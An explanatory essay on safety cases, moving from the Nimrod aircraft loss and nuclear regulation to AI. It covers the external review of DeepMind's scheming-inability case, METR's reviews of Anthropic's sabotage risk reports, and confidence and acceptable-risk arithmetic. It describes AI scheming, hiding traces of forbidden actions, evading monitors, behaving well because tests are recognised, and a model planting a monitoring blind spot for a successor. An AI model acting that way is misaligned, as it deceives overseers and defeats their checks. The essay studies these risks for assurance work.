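All three organisations assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years. That record was weaker evidence than it seemed, because by the early 2000s crews were flying the aircraft harder, in Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq, and its parts were getting older. The ministry also kept postponing the fleet's retirement because the replacement was late.

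In 1998, a review team warned of a conflict between shrinking resources and growing demands on the fleet. *The Nimrod Review* reports in *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)* that officials dismissed the warning as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". Over the next few years, the ministry's logistics organisation had to cut its costs by 20 per cent, while full airworthiness audits and the Inspectorate of Flight Safety disappeared. The project team had other priorities and fewer people checking its work.

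### After the review

The Ministry of Defence accepted 80 of the review's 84 recommendations, according to Haddon-Cave. The ministry created an independent airworthiness authority and a new structure of "duty holders", named people who are responsible for the risk to life from the aircraft they operate.

Haddon-Cave wanted to replace the term "safety case" with "risk case", because people who set out to prove that something is safe tend to conclude that it is. He recommended short documents, written in-house with help from the people who fly and repair the aircraft. The staff at the Nimrod's base had played no part in its safety case, and few knew it existed.

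He was also wary of Goal Structuring Notation, the diagrams that Kelly and McDermid use to repair safety cases, and Kelly shares some of his concerns. An engineer can write "all identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated" in a box and cite the hazard log as evidence, even though the log is less clear-cut. A reader who followed such a link to the Nimrod's log would have found H73 marked as open. The diagram is useful if someone follows the links, but it can also make an unfinished argument look complete.

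After the reforms, the Military Aviation Authority, successor to the body that Haddon-Cave proposed, found that many safety cases were still collections of evidence with no argument to connect them. Its audits showed that people had a poor understanding of how to build and use a good one. Haddon-Cave objected to treating the document as the goal, but he calls safety cases "invaluable" if people use them properly.

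### Conditions for success

Nuclear reviews and the Nimrod safety case used much the same method. Engineers listed hazards or shortfalls, ranked them and recorded which were still open. The results differed mainly because the engineers worked in different circumstances.

Safety evidence stays valid for longer when a design is stable. The Military Aviation Authority notes that in commercial aviation, the manufacturer, the maintenance company and the airline can each argue for the safety of their own part. This works because airliners fly in defined and well-understood conditions. Military aircraft do more varied and dangerous work, so someone has to bring the arguments together. On the Nimrod, the overflow and the hot pipe were dangerous only in combination, and the companies had introduced them decades apart.

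Engineers also need to know how a system fails. Nimrod crews had already seen fuel escape during refuelling and re-enter the aircraft, but this information did not reach the people writing the safety case. ONR asks nuclear operators to involve a plant's own staff in finding and fixing shortfalls, which makes this kind of omission less likely.

An independent reviewer must have the time, skill and duty to check the work. QinetiQ's independence from BAE Systems didn't help, because QinetiQ didn't read the reports.

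Finally, someone must be required to act on an open gap and have the power to stop the work. An unresolved finding could delay a project worth billions at Hinkley Point C, whereas an open hazard on the Nimrod caused no delay.

### What AI developers lack

The biggest difference between AI systems and nuclear reactors is how often they change. A review every ten years makes sense for a reactor, but if a supplier replaced the coding agent every six weeks, it would release about 87 versions in that time. As Khlaaf pointed out, general-purpose models also lack the defined conditions of use that aircraft have.

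Seth and Sankarapu argue that AI developers also know less about how their systems fail than engineers in these industries do. Such knowledge did not prevent the loss of the Nimrod, but it gives reviewers evidence to check claims against, such as a record of 30 leaks a year.

This lack of knowledge makes ALARP harder to apply. The upper estimate of the coding agent's expected loss was $50,000 a month, but the central estimate was about $5,200. Suppose a new safeguard would halve the loss and cost $10,000 a month. On the upper estimate, it would save $25,000 a month, so the company should buy it. On the central estimate, it would save $2,600, and its cost would be nearly four times the benefit. If the company rejected safeguards that cost more than three times their benefit, the two estimates would lead to opposite decisions. The sea wall's owner has a similar problem with rare floods, but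 can consult many years of tide records.

Outside review of AI has often depended on voluntary agreements with the developer. ONR's inspectors don't need the operator's agreement, because an operator cannot run a nuclear plant without a licence. The EU's AI Act places legal duties on providers of high-risk systems, but "acceptable" residual risk is a vague standard for an inspector to enforce.

AI developers also have a weaker obligation to act on a gap. In the framework that Stelling and colleagues assessed, Anthropic reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a competitor moved first. Anthropic later delayed a training run, which shows that a developer can act on a gap without an order from a regulator, but no regulator could have enforced the delay.

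A company that uses AI for one narrow job can create some of these conditions itself. The company with the coding agent could keep using one version until it had tested the next, and ask the engineers who restore deleted files to help list the hazards. It could give every open gap a deadline and a named owner. For the approval gate, verified at 90 per cent against a requirement of 95, it might require the head of operations to close the gap before a whole department starts using the agent. If the gap were still open at the deadline, the agent would automatically lose its permission to change files. The head of operations' bonus should not depend on releasing the agent on time.

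## Safety cases for AI and the test of acceptable risk

In a safety case published in May 2025, Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to do severe harm by scheming. Scheming means covertly pursuing aims that the model's developers did not intend.

Six outsiders later reviewed the case, each working about one day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes the reviewers' findings.

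### DeepMind's argument

The argument has two steps:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and a basic awareness of its own situation.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

The first step rests mainly on a comparison with employees. Ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging a company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill to sabotage one. The second step rests on DeepMind's five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. One of the situational awareness tests checks whether the model notices and removes a restriction imposed by its own settings.

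The reviewers praised the clear structure, the thoughtful tests and DeepMind's decision to publish them for others to use. They also found DeepMind unusually open about possible weaknesses in its argument.

### Defeaters and residual doubts

The reviewers used Assurance 2.0, a method in which both the author of a safety case and its reviewers look for defeaters. A defeater is a specific doubt that, if true, would undermine a step in the argument.

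For the coding agent, one defeater might be "The log checker can't detect deletions made by a script." The company could respond in three ways. It could refute the doubt by planting scripted deletions and showing that the checker detects them. It could change the system, such as by banning scripts. Or it could find that scripts make up only 5 per cent of deletions, work out that missing all of them would raise its bound on the failure rate by about 5 per cent, and have someone with authority accept that increase. The doubt would then be residual. Until somebody has assessed it, the doubt is an open defeater, as the hot pipe on the Nimrod was.

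The reviewers described 20 defeaters in DeepMind's case. DeepMind had already named ten of them, including that its stealth tests might not resemble real sabotage and that it had compared the model with very few people. It still expected the case to hold in the near future, but did not estimate the risk from any of these doubts or explain why that risk was acceptable.

Robin Bloomfield, one of the reviewers, helped create Assurance 2.0, so the team's view that the method worked well is not an independent endorsement. The team's own experience was also mixed, since many of the main problems were evident when members first read the case separately, before the structured analysis began.

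### What the case left out

| What a reviewer needs | What DeepMind provided |
|---|---|
| A definition of severe harm | Examples such as cyberattacks, but no threshold |
| A risk target | None |
| The limits of the system | Tests mostly of the model alone, with no statement of which tools, memory and monitors the claim covers |
| The setting | "Internal deployment", which could mean DeepMind or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees |
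| A period of validity | "Immediate successors" within four months, with no measurable condition for when the case expires |
| An estimate of residual risk | None |

In a separate paper, DeepMind said that society should decide which harms count as severe. The reviewers replied that, until society does, a developer must state what scale of harm its case covers. Their own definition of severe harm was more than $1 billion of damage, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident. Without a definition or a target, the case has no complete requirement against which to measure a gap.

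The loose period of validity matters because awareness and planning make a model more useful, so DeepMind would be working to improve some of the abilities whose absence made the model safe.

The reviewers also thought the tests supported less than DeepMind claimed. In their view, only two of the five stealth tests gave meaningful support. In one, the model had to do something forbidden and then hide the traces, and in the other it had to word prohibited content so that a monitor would miss it. Poor results on a third test might only mean that the model plans badly. The other two were weak evidence against DeepMind's claim. In one, models swayed people's decisions without detection 35 to 56 per cent of the time.

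Nine of the eleven awareness tests checked much the same thing, whether the model would realise it had to change a settings file, so the reviewers counted only about three distinct tests. They concluded that the results moderately supported the claim that the model could not reliably do these tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities that would matter in real use.

Better tests would not fully solve this. According to the reviewers, developers of systems that could cause severe harm typically have to demonstrate a failure probability of around one in a billion. By the rule of three, that would take 3 billion trials without a failure. At 3,000 trials a week, the company with the coding agent would need about 19,000 years. The reviewers therefore also want other kinds of evidence, such as how a developer controls changes to a model and who has the power to stop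 a release.

### Severe harm without stealth

In its comparison with employees, DeepMind assumes that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. The reviewers offer two counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the United Kingdom alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In August 2012, faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In each case, an ordinary change went through a privileged channel and the usual controls failed, without anyone needing to hide anything.

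CrowdStrike is the better example because Knight's loss was less than half of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold. Both failures were accidents, and a model trying to cause one would have to work out which change to make. But CrowdStrike shows that the assumption is false as DeepMind worded it.

DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review began and had a chance to comment on a draft. As the reviewers understand it, DeepMind worded the claim broadly on purpose because it assumed that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. This assumption explains why the claim is broader than the argument about scheming, but it also makes the case depend more on oversight, which DeepMind described only in general terms.

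The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on a release or meant it as research. They judged it by the standard for a release, under which the omissions are serious, though they say the omissions reflect the state of the field. As research, the case succeeded because outsiders could find its weak points.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The evaluation group METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, with more access to the developer than DeepMind's reviewers had. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied an unredacted report, answered written questions and let METR interview staff. An earlier version of the review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones. The final version listed 3 significant and 9 minor issues, partly because Anthropic had revised its report. DeepMind's reviewers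 had no such exchange and spent much of their time reconstructing information that the case lacked.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic sabotage by Claude Opus 4 was very low. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6, but with two major disagreements. METR thought that the model might have behaved well in some tests because it recognised them as tests, and that Anthropic had little evidence to put an upper limit on the model's capabilities. It would also have been less confident in its conclusion if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. Developers don't have that evidence when they decide whether to release a model.

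Anthropic also argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Its main evidence was a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question in the survey was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest probability staff could choose was "Unlikely", defined as less than 50 per cent.

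Five of the 16 participants first gave a different answer. After following up with them, Anthropic reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold. METR (2026) pointed out that one of the five had never directly said so. METR dropped this objection in an updated version, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

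METR agreed with the conclusion of Anthropic's report but found its evidence inadequate. It relied instead on its own tests of the model, and on months of public use without credible reports that the model had substantially automated any dangerous field of research. A safety case's conclusion can therefore be correct even when someone who has read only the safety case would have good reason to doubt it.

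Anthropic also had the right to veto publication of both the research review and *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but it redacted neither.

In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's. This narrowed the audit gap for METR but not for the public. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers. The public now has a better-informed reviewer but has to take more of that reviewer's reasoning on trust.

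### Confidence in a long argument

Even a safety case that looks sound leaves some doubt at every step, and small doubts add up. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines a seven-part fragment of an argument that an AI system would not pose an unacceptable cyber risk. Being 95 per cent confident in the conclusion requires about 99.3 per cent confidence in each part.

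If all seven parts must be true, and doubts about one have nothing to do with doubts about another, the confidences multiply. With the same confidence c in every part:

c⁷ = 0.95, so c ≈ 0.993

A second method adds up the doubts. Dividing a total doubt of 5 per cent equally among seven parts gives each about 0.7 per cent, which again means about 99.3 per cent confidence in each part.

Longer arguments need even more:

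| Confidence in each part | All of 7 parts hold | All of 50 parts hold |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 70% | 8% |
| 99% | 93% | 61% |
| 99.3% | 95% | 70% |
| 99.9% | 99.3% | 95% |

These figures would change if the doubts overlapped. If the only doubt about each of the seven parts were whether the model deliberately failed its tests, either all the parts would hold or all would fail, and 95 per cent confidence in each would give 95 per cent confidence overall. When nobody knows how the doubts overlap, adding them up is the cautious choice because it gives the lowest overall confidence consistent with the figures for the individual parts.

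An argument can also offer alternatives, only one of which has to hold. In the second step of DeepMind's argument, the model needs to lack only one of two abilities, stealth and awareness. If DeepMind were 80 per cent confident that the model lacked each ability, and the doubts were independent, it could be 96 per cent confident that the model lacked at least one. Shared doubts would lower that figure, although they raise the combined confidence when every step of an argument must hold. For example, a model that deliberately failed tests would probably fail those for both abilities. If a 10 per cent chance of this were part of both doubts, the combined figure would fall to about 89 per cent.

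Confidence in an argument is different from the probability that a system is safe. Barrett, Fox and colleagues compare such confidence to a forecaster's record. If a forecaster's predictions of sun are wrong 1 time in 20, people can be 95 per cent confident in a forecast of sun. A 5 per cent doubt about a safety case does not mean a 5 per cent chance of disaster, because the system may be safe even if the argument is wrong.

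The doubt can still make up most of the risk. Suppose a developer will accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe each year, and its safety case argues that the risk is no higher than that. If the argument is wrong, the chance might be 1 in 100. With 95 per cent confidence in the argument, the overall chance is:

0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0006

That is six times what the developer will accept, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong.

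Barrett, Fox and colleagues doubt that developers can justify confidence figures as high as 99.3 per cent, especially for judgements about the future. They tried having AI models act as experts, which makes the estimates easier to reproduce but not necessarily more accurate. They still recommend assessing confidence, because doing so exposes weak steps that the developer can repair.

### From closed gaps to acceptable risk

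A developer that has closed every gap will want to conclude that the remaining risk is acceptable. That conclusion needs five premises:

1. The requirements cover the serious harms.
2. Meeting the requirements keeps risk within tolerance.
3. The evidence verifies that the system meets them.
4. The analysis counts failures that combine.
5. Nothing relevant has changed since the analysis.

If the doubts about the premises were independent, 95 per cent confidence in the conclusion would require about 99 per cent confidence in each of the five. The limits of testing cast doubt on the premise that the evidence verifies the required levels, and new versions of the system cast doubt on the premise that nothing has changed. The other three premises concern the requirements and the analysis themselves, so no amount of testing against the requirements would show a developer whether they are true.

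### Harms outside the requirements

The coding agent's two requirements cover only destroyed data. Suppose the agent also sends the customer database to a stranger once in every 10 million tasks, at a cost of $5 million each time. At 200,000 tasks a month, this would happen about once in 50 months and cost an average of $100,000 a month. That is 40 times the $2,500 the company has agreed to accept, even though both gaps would be closed. The problem would also have a 99.7 per cent chance of never appearing in 30,000 trials.

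Langford and colleagues acknowledge that gap analysis is not meant for the rarest occurrences. This weakens the first premise, because a rare harm can account for most of the risk.

A safety case can also omit a harm because the developer had only one kind of failure in mind. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues imagine an engineer who lets a coding agent change the settings of a live service. The agent's summary is plausible, the automated tests pass and a colleague approves the change. Under normal variations in demand, the new settings set off a chain of failures across Google's cloud service, which payment companies, airlines and hospitals use. This requires neither stealth nor situational awareness, so it could happen even if all of DeepMind's claims about those abilities were true. DeepMind could answer that its case was about scheming and that other safeguards deal with mistakes. Someone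 would then have to check that the separate arguments together leave nothing out.

A list of harms can never be complete, so developers can't wait for a complete one before releasing a system. METR accepts this in practice. It agreed that low risk on each of the nine routes to sabotage in Anthropic's 2025 report would mean low sabotage risk overall. It agreed again in 2026, when the list had eight routes and no longer included leaks that sabotage the developer. But both were expert judgements that the list was broad enough. METR was less satisfied when Anthropic used AI research as an early warning for every other dangerous kind of research. It thought this was probably right but wanted an explicit argument.

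Developers can also limit harms that they have not thought of. If the coding agent has no network connection, it cannot send the database to anyone or do any other harm that needs a connection, whether or not the developers have listed it.

### Requirements that are too weak

If the company would accept losing at most $1,000 a month, closing both of the coding agent's gaps could still leave too much risk. The requirements have to follow from the risk tolerance, which is why the lack of a risk target is a serious flaw in DeepMind's case.

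Anthropic's survey has the same weakness. Even if all 16 employees had chosen "less than 50 per cent", the chance could still have been 40 per cent, which is not very low.

A requirement can also fail to cover a risk because of how it is worded. Anthropic asked whether its model could fully automate research. METR pointed out that AI could write all the code, run every experiment and analyse the results while humans only chose the direction. This would fall short of full automation, but progress could still speed up enormously, with much the same dangers.

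Some developers would object that nobody can calculate the probability of an unprecedented catastrophe, so any requirement derived from one would be made up. They could instead set a warning threshold well short of the danger. For example, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July 2026 had crossed the company's early warning threshold, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. A threshold with a margin is meant to be crossed while the risk is still low, so that the developer has time to act.

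This is a good answer as long as the margin leaves enough time to build the safeguards. To judge this, the developer needs to know how fast its models are improving, though it may not need to know the probability of a catastrophe.

### Failures that combine

If each of eight independent routes to sabotage has a 1 per cent chance of leading to a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is about 7.7 per cent. METR's view that eight low risks make a low total is therefore sound only if each risk is low enough that the combined risk is also low.

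Adding them up still misses the ways in which one failure can cause another. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of running without authorisation if the developer's safety research is sound, but a 1 in 10 chance if an earlier model has sabotaged that research. If the chance of such sabotage is 1 per cent, the total is:

0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.1 ≈ 0.002

In this invented example, a connection that matters only 1 per cent of the time doubles the risk. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues describe how such a connection could arise. A model that helps to write monitoring software could leave a small blind spot, for example by making a scanner skip certain files, and nothing would go wrong until a more capable successor found it. A safety case that covered only one of the two models could still pass.

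The reviewers give two more examples. DeepMind's safety framework assesses misuse and misalignment separately, so it does not cover a person misusing a misaligned model. Many copies of a model, each with limited permissions, might together have access to almost an entire network.

Nobody can study every combination of routes, since even eight routes have 28 pairs and 247 combinations of two or more. But an analyst can look for parts that several routes share. The reviewers drew a model of a typical AI deployment with 11 components, including the language model, its memory, its tools, the monitors, the logs and the people who approve its work. If the monitors, the investigators and the emergency shutdown all rely on the same logs, a fault in the logs could disable all three. Checking the logs would then be a better use of time than working through all 247 combinations.

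### Two views of acceptance

Even if all five premises hold, they show only that the risk is within a tolerance someone set, not that this person was entitled to set it. Two proposals from 2026 differ on how to approach the question of entitlement.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) starts from established safety engineering. A developer first tries to eliminate each hazard. If it can't, it makes the harm less likely or less severe, then documents the risk that remains. A named risk owner decides whether to accept that risk or spend more on reducing it. The test is ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), the British rule that risk must be reduced until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This work should begin before training. Feakins and colleagues draw a comparison with aircraft, which are safe because of engineering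 decisions made throughout development, not just because test planes don't crash.

The worked example concerns AI help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A developer cannot remove every dangerous fact from its training data, so it trains the model on human ratings to refuse dangerous requests. Some harmful answers still get through, so it also trains the model to reason about its safety rules before answering. The risk owner may then accept the model's greater tendency to flatter users, a side effect of training on human ratings.

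The sequence is easy to follow and leaves a record of who decided what. However, the risk the owner accepts in the example is a side effect of the training. The example gives no estimate of how often the model would still help someone build a weapon, which is the residual risk that matters most.

Feakins and colleagues also note that any chance of human extinction, however small, might seem to make the risk infinite, and suggest that ALARP avoids this problem. ALARP does so only if someone puts a finite value on the harm or sets a maximum acceptable probability. If the harm is infinite, no cost of reducing the risk is ever disproportionate, and the owner could never stop reducing it.

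van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptable Misalignment*, reject the idea that a risk becomes acceptable because a developer has done everything it can. They write about robots that keep learning after people start using them, and they think some misalignment is unavoidable. The remaining risk is acceptable only if it meets three conditions:

- It is limited. There are credible bounds on the harm, taking into account how many people it could affect, how vulnerable they are and whether anyone could undo it.
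- It is justified. The developer can publicly defend who bears the risk, who has the power to accept it and who can get protection or compensation.
- The judgement is open to revision. They give the example of playground equipment that once seemed safe but now burns children in hotter summers.

They would introduce such robots in stages, as a social experiment that people can stop, with public settings before private homes.

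These conditions cover what the risk owner's calculation can miss. A company might accept a risk that falls almost entirely on its workers or customers, and people may put up with a technology only because they lack information or an alternative. But the conditions set no thresholds, so "limited" and "justified" could be as hard to enforce as the AI Act's "acceptable". Van Lier and colleagues also say that a low probability does not make a catastrophic or irreversible harm acceptable. Read strictly, that would rule out nuclear power stations, which regulators license because a severe accident is sufficiently unlikely.

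For the coding agent, how much the two views differ depends mostly on whose data is at risk. If the agent can destroy only the company's own files, the head of operations can reasonably accept an expected loss of $2,500 a month, provided no cheap safeguard would reduce it. If the files are patients' medical records, the head of operations would be accepting a risk for patients who may not know the agent exists. The company would then owe those patients an explanation, a way to recover what they lose and a way to have the decision reconsidered.
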